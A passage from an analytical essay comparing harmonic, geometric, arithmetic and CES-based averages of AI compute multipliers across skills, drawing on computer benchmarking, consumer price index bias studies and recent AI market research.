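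John raises a similar doubt about SPEC's benchmarks. Their official running times ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 units, apparently because they took that long on a reference machine, and John asks how carefully those durations were chosen. Weighting tasks by the compute the old method used is right for someone who will have to run the same workload again. For anyone else, it gives the most weight to the tasks that happened to need the most compute under the old method.

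### A workload or a sample of programs

The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* goes further, arguing that with three or more computers the geometric mean generally does not predict the running times of any workload. *Metrics to Evaluate Performance*, a set of lecture slides, demonstrates this on Smith's computers. The geometric mean rates Computers 1 and 2 as equally fast and Computer 3 as about 1.6 times as fast. Computers 1 and 2 take the same time only if Program 1 runs 100 times for each run of Program 2, in which case both take 1,100 seconds. But Computer 3 takes 2,020 seconds on that workload, almost twice as long.

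Defenders of the geometric mean answer that it was never meant to predict a workload. Mashey's *Summarizing performance is no mean feat* (2005) distinguishes analysing a workload from comparing relative performance. A laboratory that knows which programs it runs, and how often, can add up the times. Mashey's *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004) describes a benchmark suite as a sample from a larger population of programs. Iqbal and John (2010) explain that Mashey expects the results to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, in which case the geometric mean estimates the middle of the population.

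This is a good defence of the geometric mean as a description of a typical program or skill, but not as a forecast of total compute. Suppose a laboratory will train a skill drawn at random from the population, and skills that need more compute are no more likely to improve. The expected new compute is then the expected old compute times the *arithmetic* mean of the ratios of new to old compute. That arithmetic mean is the reciprocal of the harmonic mean of the multipliers, so this case again leads to the harmonic mean. The analyst still has to decide what to estimate, so sampling alone does not determine which mean to use.

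#### Equal work and equal time

Eeckhout's *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (2024) renewed the criticism of the geometric mean and proposed replacing it with a harmonic mean, in an equal-work or an equal-time version. In the equal-work version, every program executes the same number of instructions, so the analyst takes the harmonic mean of each computer's speeds and divides one mean by the other. In the equal-time version, every program takes the same time on the old computer, so the analyst takes the plain harmonic mean of the speedups.

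These versions can give very different results. For Smith's Computers 1 and 3, if operations stand in for instructions, the equal-work speedup is 25 and the equal-time speedup is about 0.1. Compute multipliers allow only the equal-time version, with compute in place of time, because researchers have no unit like the instruction for saying that learning to translate and learning to add are the same amount of work.

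Nematallah replies that Eeckhout's proposal implicitly assumes that someone runs all the benchmarks back to back and cares about the absolute time saved. Nematallah prefers the geometric mean for independent programs but accepts a weighted harmonic mean for the parts of one program, such as the short samples that engineers simulate to estimate the whole program's running time. The two therefore disagree about whether benchmarks resemble parts of one job.

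Researchers who test AI-written code have used both the harmonic and the geometric mean. *GSO* (2025) uses the harmonic mean because the geometric mean can hide a serious slowdown. If a change makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the speedups are 0.1 and 1,000, and their geometric mean is 10. Their harmonic mean is 0.2, which is correct if the tests originally took equal time, because the pair now takes five times as long. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean to compare a model's fix for a software fault with a human's. Neither fix is the natural baseline, so swapping them should not affect the conclusion. A compute multiplier usually has a natural baseline, the old method, so it is more like the comparison in *GSO*. But when two new methods are compared with each other, neither is the natural baseline, and the ratio of totals is safer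 than a plain harmonic mean.

### The ceiling set by skills that do not improve

A skill with no gain needs as much compute as before. If such skills used half of the old compute, the new total can't fall below half of the old one, so the overall saving can't exceed twofold.

| Multiplier on the other half | Overall saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

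If a share u of the old compute went to skills with no gain, the overall multiplier can't exceed 1/u. That limit is 10 if the share is a tenth and 1.11 if it is nine tenths.

Computer designers know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on parallel processors. Suppose extra processors speed up a fraction p of a program's original running time by a factor of s and leave the rest alone. The whole program then speeds up by

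1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.5 and s = 100, this is 1.98, as in the table. Nematallah derives the law as a special case of the weighted harmonic mean, in which a program has two parts and one has a speedup of 1.

Nematallah also calculates that with ten values, letting one grow without limit raises the harmonic mean by at most 11%. This is correct if the ten values start equal, but if they don't, raising the smallest can increase the mean by far more. For example, one multiplier of 1 and nine of 100 have a harmonic mean of 9.2. Letting one of the large multipliers grow without limit raises the mean only to 9.3, while doing the same to the smallest raises it to 111.

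The ceiling can therefore guide research. After a method with multipliers of 100 and 1, the skill that did not improve takes 50 of the remaining 50.5 units. A tenfold gain on that skill would raise the total saving from 1.98 to 18, while a tenfold gain on the other would raise it only to 2.00. The weights used to average the next method's multipliers also have to change, because a plain harmonic mean would weight both skills equally when one now takes 99% of the compute. *Metrics to Evaluate Performance* makes a similar point about computers and advises updating the reference machine every year or so.

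Amdahl's law applies more strictly to a program than to a list of skills. A program has to run all its parts to finish, whereas people can shift their work towards the skills that now need less compute.

### One model for many skills

The derivation adds up the compute spent on separate skills, but laboratories do not normally train a separate model for each skill. A general model learns arithmetic and translation in the same training run, and a run of 10²⁵ operations need not consist of 5 × 10²⁴ for each. "The same work" therefore has to be defined differently for a general model.

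The laboratory may want a new model at least as good as the old one on every skill. If the old model used compute C, the new method reaches the old score on skill i with C/mᵢ. A single run serves all the skills, so the laboratory needs the largest of these amounts, not their sum. Compute therefore falls by a factor equal to the smallest multiplier. If the multipliers are 100 for one skill and 1 for translation, the laboratory saves nothing, because any smaller run would make the model worse at translation. For Minerva with majority voting, the smallest multiplier is 6, while the harmonic mean is 16.

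The harmonic mean always lies between the smallest multiplier and n times that multiplier, where n is the number of skills. With two skills, it overstates this kind of saving by at most a factor of two. If 99 of 100 skills have enormous multipliers and the other has a multiplier of 1, the harmonic mean is close to 100, even though the laboratory cannot shrink its training run.

Matching every score is a demanding standard, and the new model's large gains on some skills don't count toward it. If the laboratory only has to match the old *average* score, gains on one skill can make up for losses on another. The saving is then the geometric mean if each tenfold increase in compute raises the score on every skill by the same fixed amount.

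| What the laboratory reproduces | Saving with multipliers of 100 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Every old score, with a separate model for each skill and equal old costs | 1.98 |
| Every old score, with one general model | 1 |
| The old average score, with one general model | 10 |

A general model's compute can still be written as a sum over skills if we split it according to the training data. For a model of a given size, every token of training text takes the same amount of compute, so if 20% of the tokens are code, 20% of the compute went to code. Suppose each kind of text taught only its own skill, and a new method needed mᵢ times fewer tokens of kind i. Total compute would then fall by a factor equal to the harmonic mean of the multipliers, weighted by each skill's share of the tokens.

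In practice, a text on one subject often helps with others, and a lot of training text belongs to no particular skill. Adding up the compute for each skill is more realistic when developers fine-tune a model on separate sets of problems for each skill, since they can count the compute spent on each set. A sum is even more realistic for running a finished model, because a customer with a fixed list of tasks pays the total cost of all of them. But a multiplier for training compute does not measure the change in the cost of running the model on each task, which this sum requires.

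## The case for the arithmetic mean

A laboratory with a more efficient method usually uses at least as much compute as before to get a better model, rather than repeating last year's work for less money. It may then want to know how much compute the old method would have needed to match that model.

### Matching the new output

Suppose a laboratory now spends c units of compute on each of n skills, with a separate model for each. To match the new score on skill i, the old method would need cmᵢ units. The old method's total divided by the new total is

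(cm₁ + … + cmₙ) / (nc) = (m₁ + … + mₙ) / n,

which is the arithmetic mean of the multipliers. The derivation requires an equal split of compute under the new method, whereas the harmonic mean requires an equal split under the old one.

With multipliers of 100 and 1 and a budget of 100 units, the two questions have very different answers:

| Task | Old method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
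| Repeat the old work | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Match the new output | 5,000 + 50 = 5,050 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50.5 |

Both ratios are correct. In the second row, the first skill's target is a much higher score, which the old method would need 5,000 units to reach.

The same two answers arise for computers. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.98 if half of a program's time on the *old* machine went to work that now runs 100 times as fast. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with a faster machine tend to run larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If a fraction p of the time on the *new* machine goes to work that runs s times as fast, the old machine would need (1 − p) + ps times as long for the same work, which is 50.5 times as long when p = 0.5 and s = 100.

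The four steps that Davidson and colleagues use to calculate a multiplier suit the arithmetic mean, because the steps estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new method's score. The harmonic mean needs the reduction in compute at the old method's score, which can be a different number. Suppose the new method, given 50 units of compute, scores as high as the old method would with 5,000, but needs 2 units to match the old method's score with 50. The multiplier is 100 in the first comparison and 25 in the second. A researcher who knows only the first multiplier can't work out how much compute the new method saves at the old score.

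The answer also depends on how the laboratory divides its compute, because the mean weights each multiplier by its skill's share of the new compute. If the laboratory responds to the gain by spending 1 unit on the improved skill and 99 on the other, the weighted mean is (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99, almost the same as the multiplier for repeating the old work.

For a single general model, the arithmetic mean is too low. One training run trains every skill, so the old method needs a run large enough for the skill with the largest multiplier. That run will match or exceed the new scores on all the other skills. With multipliers of 100 and 1, the old method needs 100 times the compute, but the arithmetic mean is 50.5. For Minerva with majority voting, the largest multiplier is 1,200,000. The arithmetic mean is about a quarter of that, because there are four tests and the other three multipliers add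 almost nothing to the sum.

#### Whether anyone would do it

This argument is weak mainly because hardly anyone would use the old method to match the new output. The smallest version of PaLM, the model behind Minerva, took about 4 × 10²² operations to train. Multiplying that by 1,200,000 gives more than 4 × 10²⁸ operations, over 400 times the 10²⁶ that the largest training runs had probably passed by 2025. A laboratory without the new method would have accepted a lower mathematics score.

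Music streaming has the same problem. A subscriber might pay £10 a month for access to 10,000 albums that would cost £10 each in a shop. This has not saved them £100,000, because they would never have bought all the albums.

The comparison is more realistic for a rival laboratory that has only the old method and wants to catch up. The rival would need 5,050 units of compute to match both scores, while the laboratory with the new method needs 100. But even the rival could use 50 units to match the second score and give up on the first.

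### Sampling skills at random

Nobody can test every skill, so an average over benchmarks is an estimate from a sample. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. If researchers choose skills at random, the arithmetic mean of the multipliers for those skills is an unbiased estimate of the arithmetic mean over all skills, whereas the geometric mean of the sample is a biased estimate of the geometric mean over all skills.

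Suppose half of all skills have a multiplier of 100 and half have a multiplier of 1, and a researcher tests two at random. Both multipliers are 100 a quarter of the time, both are 1 a quarter of the time, and the researcher finds one of each half of the time. The sample's geometric mean is therefore 100, 1 or 10, and these average 30.25, three times the true value of 10. Larger samples reduce the error:

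| Skills tested | Average arithmetic mean | Average geometric mean | Average harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5 | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| All (true value) | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |

The average of the sample's logarithms is an unbiased estimate, but converting it back into a multiplier introduces a bias, for the same reason that an arithmetic mean is higher than a geometric one.

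#### The bias in American price data

This bias became a practical concern in January 1999, when the United States adopted the geometric mean for about 61% of its consumer price index. *Small Sample Bias in Geometric Mean Seasoned CPI Component Indexes* (McClelland and Reinsdorf, 1999) compares the geometric index with a modified Laspeyres index. It tentatively concludes that the geometric index had a larger bias that grew over time, while the modified Laspeyres index's bias fluctuated. *Random Errors and Superlative Indexes* (Greenlees, 2001) puts the proportional bias of a geometric index at about half the variance of the sample index.

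*Analytical Bias Reduction for Small Samples in the US Consumer Price Index* (Bradley, 2005) estimates how much small-sample bias affects measured inflation. The index combines 8,018 cells, such as apples in Boston. Cells that use the geometric mean have about ten prices on average, but many cells have fewer than five. Correcting for small samples lowered measured inflation by an average of 0.27 percentage points a year from the end of 1998 to the end of 2003, and 96% of the correction came from cells that use the geometric mean. The correction was at least as large as the reduction of about 0.2 points a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New CPI estimator expected to lower inflation rate by 0.2 percent* (1999) predicted from adopting the geometric mean.

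Bradley warns against treating 0.27 points as a fixed yearly bias, because the bias depends on how much prices vary within each cell. Food and clothing, whose prices change sharply whenever shops hold sales, accounted for about a fifth of the index's growth but two-thirds of the correction. The index also multiplies monthly changes together, so the errors compound.

#### The bias in compute multipliers

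Compute multipliers vary far more than prices, so the bias can be much larger. If the logarithms of the multipliers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the geometric mean of n of them is too high on average by a factor of

e^(σ²/(2n)).

For ten items with σ = 0.34, which roughly matched the spread of British clothing prices, the error is 0.6%. With σ = 2.3, when multipliers typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of 10, the error is 30% for ten skills, and for four skills the estimate is almost twice the true value.

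*Statistical inference*, a page from an online course on price indexes, gives a simple correction, dividing the geometric mean by 1 + σ²/(2n), but adds that statisticians do not usually bother. The correction works poorly on widely spread multipliers. If Minerva's four tests were treated as a random sample, it would lower the geometric mean from 675 to 135, while dividing by the bell-curve formula would lower it to 12.

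#### What unbiasedness leaves open

These errors count against the geometric mean only if the researcher reports a multiplier. Greenlees notes that the *logarithm* of a geometric index is unbiased, so a researcher who reports gains in orders of magnitude avoids them.

Random sampling does not favour the arithmetic mean of multipliers over the harmonic mean. A sample's average multiplier is an unbiased estimate of the population's average multiplier, and the same is true of the average reciprocal, which determines the harmonic mean. The researcher still has to decide which average to estimate.

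An unbiased estimate can also be wrong nearly every time. Suppose one skill in 100 has a multiplier of 10,000 and the rest have a multiplier of 1, so the true arithmetic mean is about 101. A random sample of ten skills misses the improved ones about 90% of the time and gives an average of 1. The other 10% of the time, the average is about 1,000 or more.

Benchmarks are not a random sample. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may be tempted to choose tests and measures that exaggerate their method's benefits, and that they are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes the method look good. Suppose a method has a multiplier of 100 on a tenth of skills and 1 on the rest, and its developers are nine times as likely to publish a test that shows a gain as one that doesn't. Half of the published multipliers will then be 100, and their arithmetic mean will be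 about 50.5 instead of the true 10.9, however many tests the developers publish. The geometric mean will rise by a larger factor, from 1.6 to 10.

Davidson and colleagues suggest specifying the benchmarks before running the experiments, which would prevent this kind of selection. The benchmarks would still not be a random sample of skills, because nobody has a complete list of skills or a rule for whether algebra and geometry count as one skill or two. Price statisticians have a milder version of this problem. Levell notes that the ONS relies partly on judgement to choose representative items.

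### Why the defence of Carli does not carry over

The statistical defence of the Carli price index supports the harmonic mean of compute multipliers, although it resembles the sampling argument and also defends an arithmetic mean. This is because a Carli index of compute costs corresponds to the harmonic mean of the multipliers. Carli's defenders want to estimate the cost of the old basket of goods, which is the equivalent of the old work.

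The arithmetic mean of the multipliers corresponds to a different price index, the Paasche index, which compares the cost of the *new* basket at new and old prices. Greenlees writes it as a harmonic mean of price relatives, weighted by each item's share of new spending. If the new shares are equal, as in the derivation above, the Paasche index of compute costs is 0.0198, and its reciprocal is the arithmetic mean, 50.5.

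Without weights, this index is the harmonic mean of price relatives, which fails the time reversal test. In Levell's example of two shops that swap prices and then swap back, the chained index falls by 4.8%. If compute costs moved in the same way, the arithmetic mean of the multipliers would show a 5% gain in efficiency where there was none.

### Detecting a large gain in one skill

Some people want an average that reacts strongly to a large gain in a single skill. Davidson and colleagues warn that techniques applied after training could improve a model in a narrow but dangerous domain. Their example is a system that connected GPT-4 to lab equipment. Given a short request to make a substance such as ibuprofen, it could search the web, plan a procedure and write code for the laboratory's robots. They think further improvements of this kind could become useful for making weapons. Fine-tuning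 typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so far more people can afford such improvements than can afford to train a leading model.

Suppose a technique has a multiplier of 1,000 on one dangerous skill and 1 on each of 19 others. The arithmetic mean is 51, the geometric mean 1.4 and the harmonic mean 1.05. A regulator who saw only the geometric or harmonic mean might conclude that the technique hardly mattered.

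The arithmetic mean also gives an upper limit on the gain in any single test, even when the individual results aren't reported. Since all the multipliers are positive, none can exceed the number of tests times the arithmetic mean. If 20 tests have an arithmetic mean of 5, no multiplier is above 100.

But the largest multiplier, reported with the name of the skill, serves this purpose better. An arithmetic mean of 51 could come from 20 skills that each improved 51-fold, or from a 1,000-fold gain in translation and no gain in the other 19. Adding 80 harmless tests with no gain would also cut the mean from 51 to 11, while the largest multiplier would still be 1,000.

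The largest measured multiplier tends to be too high, because it often comes from a test whose error happened to be upwards. If ten skills all had a true multiplier of 5 and each measurement was typically wrong by a factor of 2, the largest result would usually be around 14. A regulator should measure that skill again before acting on the result.

Even an accurate multiplier is a poor measure of danger. A gain of 2 might make a nearly competent chemist dangerous, while a gain of 1,000 might leave a very poor chemist still bad at chemistry. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend testing what a model can do with the best available techniques, and treating the result as a lower bound because later techniques may raise it. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that a developer introduces protective measures before the model reaches the level of concern. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy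 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if it passed at least half of the tasks.

Some dangerous improvements have no compute multiplier, so they can't be included in an average. Davidson and colleagues give none for the chemistry system, because a language model without the equipment cannot do the task, however much compute is used to train it.

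## How far a gain in one skill makes up for none in another

The harmonic mean applies to people who want the same work as before, and the arithmetic mean to people who would use any amount of compute for the work they choose after getting the new method. Most people are in between. If the method cuts the compute needed for arithmetic by a factor of 100, but not for translation, many users will do more arithmetic and perhaps less translation. The method's value to them depends partly on how willing they are to make that change. Economists have a formula that represents this willingness with one number, and it gives the harmonic, geometric or arithmetic mean depending on that number.

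### The elasticity of substitution

The formula comes from what price statisticians call the economic approach, which is based on the least a household must spend to stay as well off as before. *At What Price?* (National Academies, 2002) explains that such a cost-of-living index, unlike the cost of a fixed basket, allows for people switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper. The equivalent for AI is the least compute needed to produce work worth as much to the user as the old work.

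The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people switch between skills as their relative price changes. If arithmetic becomes 1% cheaper relative to translation, the user buys about σ% more arithmetic relative to translation. A user with σ = 0 always wants the two in the same proportions. Economists often assume that σ is the same at all prices, which they call constant elasticity of substitution (CES).

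### The Lloyd-Moulton formula

Let pᵢ be the compute that the old method needs for one unit of work on skill i, and let aᵢ be a weight for how much the user values that work. With CES, the least compute that gives the user one unit of value is

c = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)).

A user who minimises cost spends this share of the compute on skill i:

sᵢ = aᵢpᵢ^(1−σ) / (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−σ)).

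The new method divides each pᵢ by its multiplier mᵢ, which multiplies each term in c by mᵢ^(σ−1). Dividing the new c by the old one therefore gives

(s₁m₁^(σ−1) + … + sₙmₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(1−σ)).

The prices and weights have dropped out, leaving only the old shares. Diewert's chapter for the IMF, *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021), proves this result for prices. It is known as the Lloyd-Moulton index, after the two economists who derived it independently in 1975 and 1996. Its reciprocal is the average multiplier:

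M = (s₁m₁^(σ−1) + … + sₙmₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

If the old shares are equal, the three means are special cases:

- At σ = 0, both exponents are −1, and M is the harmonic mean.
- As σ approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean. When σ − 1 is a tiny number e, m^e is close to 1 + e × ln m, so the formula averages the logarithms.
- At σ = 2, both exponents are 1, and M is the arithmetic mean.

As σ grows without limit, M approaches the largest multiplier.

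The next table uses multipliers of 100 for arithmetic and 1 for translation, with equal old shares. The last two columns show the amount of each kind of work, relative to before, if the user cut total compute until the new work was worth as much as the old.

| σ | Average multiplier | Share of new compute spent on arithmetic | Arithmetic done | Translation done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
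| 0.5 | 3.3 | 9% | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 91% | 6.0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 99% | 3.9 | 0.0004 |

At σ = 1, the user is just as happy with ten times the arithmetic and a tenth of the translation as with the original amounts. An average below the geometric mean suits someone who would refuse that trade. The arithmetic mean suits only a user who would give up almost all translation for about four times as much arithmetic.

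#### Why the geometric mean means constant shares

At σ = 1, if the compute needed to use one skill falls 100-fold relative to another, people use the first 100 times as much relative to the second, so the split of compute between the two doesn't change. A user with 100 units of compute would put 50 into each skill before and after the new method arrives.

This user could correctly report all three means: 1.98 for repeating the old work, 50.5 for matching the new work with the old method, and 10 for the gain in value. The gain in value is 10 because 10 units of compute, split equally between the two skills, would now leave the user as well off as 100 units did before.

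The arithmetic mean at σ = 2 does not come from the argument about matching new output, which weights the multipliers by the new shares. A user with σ = 2 who starts from an equal split ends up spending 99% of the compute on arithmetic. The old method would need 99 times the compute to match the new output, but the new method is only 50.5 times as good for this user.

#### What the formula assumes

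The formula assumes that twice the compute produces twice as much work. That is reasonable for someone who buys translated pages or solved problems from a finished model. It is less reasonable for training, because test scores rise much more slowly than compute and one run trains every skill. This is also why the scale does not include the smallest multiplier, which is the saving for a laboratory that must match every old score with one general model. No value of σ from 0 upwards gives an average below the harmonic mean.

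A small change in σ can change the average a lot when the multipliers are far apart. Minerva with majority voting has four multipliers ranging from 6 to 1,200,000, and their average is about 230 at σ = 0.9 and 2,400 at σ = 1.1.

### Whether AI skills can replace one another

The case for a low σ is that many jobs need several skills at once. An AI agent that writes software has to understand the request, write the code and test it, and its work may be useless if it fails at any of these. Cutting the compute needed for coding by a factor of 100 does not reduce the amount of testing. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar possibility for the whole economy. Even a large fall in the price of AI may add little to output if AI spreads mainly through tasks that were not holding production back.

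Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an arithmetic mean of test scores is wrong for measuring general intelligence because it allows strength in one ability to make up for a complete lack of another. Over ten abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about 0. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and its geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

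Fourati prefers to average the results over a range of means from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Fourati supports this by noting that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, since GPT-5's score on an easier test would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

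The same mean also implies a different σ for scores than for multipliers:

| Mean | σ if applied to scores | σ if applied to multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Unlimited | 2 |
| Geometric | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 0.5 | 0 |

Scores measure how much of each skill a model has, whereas multipliers measure how much less compute each skill now takes, and the user can still choose how much of each skill to get. Someone who thinks the harmonic mean is right for scores should therefore use σ = 0.5 for multipliers. For multipliers of 100 and 1, this gives an average of 3.3, compared with 1.98 for the harmonic mean.

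σ could be high because people choose which jobs to give to AI. A company can use AI only for the work AI does cheaply, and have its staff do the rest or leave it undone. One skill can also sometimes replace another within a job. For example, a model that is bad at long division can write a short program to do it.

Users can also get a missing skill from another model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. No model led in every use. Programmers chose models close to the best, while people who needed translations mostly chose much weaker ones. But records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service suggest that few firms combine models. More than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

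Both cases can be right, because σ can be low within a job and high between jobs. Suppose a company uses a quarter of its compute for coding, with a multiplier of 100, a quarter for testing, with a multiplier of 1, and half for translation, with a multiplier of 10. If software always needs coding and testing in the same proportions (σ = 0), its multiplier is their harmonic mean, 1.98. If the company switches easily between software and translation (σ = 2), the overall average is (1.98 + 10)/2, or about 6. The average would be 3.3 with σ = 0 throughout and 30 with σ = 2 throughout.

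A single CES formula cannot represent this company, because it requires the same σ for every pair of skills. According to the IMF chapter, that assumption may be unreasonable for a group of very different products, and arithmetic and translation are arguably very different skills.

### Estimates of σ

I found no estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI skills. The closest figures from 2025 and 2026 measure substitution between sellers, between models, or between AI and workers.

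Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same open-weight model. When a seller cut its price by 1% relative to the others, its usage rose by about 1.1%. If demand is CES, σ between sellers would be about 1.1. This is surprisingly low for nearly identical products, possibly because customers take time to switch. Part of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a seller automatically.

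*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) grouped models by company and market tier and followed their use for 27 weeks. When one group's price rose by 1%, use of another group of the same kind, open or proprietary, rose by an average of 0.126%. Use of a group of the other kind rose by only 0.008%. The parameter σ in Lisk's model, estimated at 0.78, measures how closely products of the same kind compete and is not an elasticity of substitution.

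These results show that users don't treat all models as interchangeable, but not whether a user would accept more arithmetic in place of translation, since a developer can switch models and give the new one the same work.

Studies of AI and employment often assume a value of σ. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses σ = 0.5 between AI and human skill and contrasts it with σ = 5. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 for AI and workers, and notes that no direct estimates exist for Latin America. If σ between skills were also between 0.8 and 1.6, the average of 100 and 1 could range from 6 to 35.

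Price statisticians have more evidence for choosing σ. The IMF chapter describes how Matthew Shapiro and David Wilcox did so for American consumer prices from 1986 to 1995. They calculated an index using spending data from both periods, then chose 0.7 as the σ that brought the Lloyd-Moulton index closest to it. Since January 2015, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used the Lloyd-Moulton formula for early versions of its chained consumer price index, before full spending data arrive. With σ = 0.7, the average of 100 and 1 would be 4.8, but shoppers' choices between groceries and petrol are poor evidence about AI skills.

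#### How to estimate it for AI skills

A researcher could estimate σ from spending records. With CES, the ratio of spending on two skills changes according to

log(new ratio / old ratio) = (σ − 1) × log(m₁/m₂).

Bontadini and colleagues use a relation of this form for AI and labour. Suppose coding becomes ten times cheaper relative to translation, and spending on coding doubles relative to translation. Then σ − 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so σ is about 1.3. If the spending ratio had stayed the same, σ would be 1.

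Spending also changes for reasons other than price. People may spend more on AI coding because models can now do jobs they could not do before at any price. The calculation would count this extra spending as a response to cheaper coding, so its estimate of σ would be too high.

### How economists combine AI prices

An index that uses spending from both periods can allow for switching without an estimate of σ. The Fisher index does this by taking the geometric mean of an index for the old basket and an index for the new one. For multipliers of 100 and 1 and equal old shares, it gives an average of exactly 10 if σ = 1. If σ = 2, it gives 14, far below the correct 50.5, because the formula is reliable only when prices and quantities change moderately. Chaining the index over short periods makes each change smaller.

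Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper from June 2026, use a chained Fisher index for the price of running AI models. Their method is as follows:

1. Sort the models on OpenRouter into tiers of intelligence, and find the lowest price per token in each tier.
2. Compare each month with the one before, using only tiers that already existed in the earlier month.
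3. Multiply the monthly Fisher indexes together. The result falls by about 97% a year, or 35-fold.
4. Allow for models' answers becoming about 2.2 times as long each year. This leaves a fall of about 94%, or 16-fold.

The index averages over tiers of intelligence, not over skills. The tiers come from a score that already combines several benchmarks, so the Fisher formula does not determine how far a gain in coding can make up for none in translation.

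Korinek and McKelvey then combine the output of running models with the output of training them. For training, they use the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. They assume that each activity takes half the compute. In 2024, the quality-adjusted output of running models grew by 3,798% and that of training by 782%. They put total growth at 2,290%, the arithmetic mean of the two.

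The choice of mean also matters here, because the two outputs grew by factors of 39 and 8.8, which have an arithmetic mean of 23.9 and a geometric mean of 18.5. With equal spending shares in both years, a Fisher index would also give 18.5, or growth of about 1,750%. Korinek and McKelvey do use a chained Fisher index for their broader measure, "AI GDP", which subtracts inputs such as electricity, and get growth of about 2,600%. They caution that better benchmark scores may not raise economic value by as much.

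Bontadini and colleagues divide the price per token of leading models by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their preliminary index falls by 38.5% a year, or a factor of only 1.6. This method treats the score as an amount of output. GPT-5 scores 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, so a token from GPT-5 counts as 15% more output. If Epoch AI had set the scale 100 points lower, the scores would be 50 and 30, and a token from GPT-5 would count as 67% more output.

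### Equal shares are an assumption

The Lloyd-Moulton formula needs each skill's share of the old compute as well as σ. The plain means assume that the shares are equal, and this can matter as much as the choice of mean. For multipliers of 100 and 1:

| Old share of the improved skill | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 63 | 90.1 |

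Diewert calls the resulting error "weighting bias", because a formula that uses only prices cannot reflect how important each product is to the people who buy it.

Levell defends equal shares on the grounds that they add the least information, but they make the result depend on how the researcher lists the skills. If arithmetic is split into addition and multiplication, each with a multiplier of 100, equal shares give each of the three skills a third. The geometric mean then rises from 10 to 21.5, although nothing about the method has changed. With actual shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, it would still be 10.

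Levell's case for the geometric mean assumes that the shares are still equal after the change. That is a modest assumption when prices move by a few per cent. But when one skill takes 100 times less compute, its share could fall from 50% to 9% if σ is 0.5, or rise to 91% if σ is 1.5.

Spending records could replace the assumption for finished models, since marketplaces such as OpenRouter already sort some usage by purpose. The assumption is harder to replace for training, because no record shows how much of a run's compute went to each skill.

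## Extreme, unlimited and missing multipliers

A single multiplier can determine the average, even when we know how much each skill matters and how far one skill can replace another. Some published multipliers are in the thousands or millions, and others are only lower bounds. Some skills have no finite multiplier, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one on them.

### How much one multiplier can move each mean

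If one multiplier mᵢ rises by 1%, each mean rises by some fraction of 1%. That fraction is the multiplier's influence on the mean:

- Arithmetic: mᵢ / (m₁ + … + mₙ)
- Geometric: 1/n
- Harmonic: (1/mᵢ) / (1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ)

For each mean, the influences of all the multipliers add up to 100%. MIRI's twelve yearly rates of progress range from 2.1 to 29,985. The highest rate has 98.7% of the influence on the arithmetic mean and 0.003% on the harmonic mean. The lowest has 40% of the influence on the harmonic mean. All twelve rates have equal influence on the geometric mean, about 8% each.

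Doubling the highest rate almost doubles the arithmetic mean, from 2,532 to 5,030. It raises the geometric mean by 6%, a factor of 2^(1/12), and leaves the harmonic mean at 10.1. Doubling the lowest rate raises the harmonic mean by 25%.

Dropping a rate altogether has these effects:

| Rates used | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 2,532 | 30 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
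| Without the highest (29,985) | 36 | 16 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| Without the lowest (2.1) | 2,761 | 39 | 15 | 16.5 |

The geometric mean almost halves without the highest rate, so taking logarithms reduces the effect of an extreme value but doesn't remove it. The harmonic mean falls slightly, but only because the number of rates drops from twelve to eleven while the sum of their reciprocals hardly changes.

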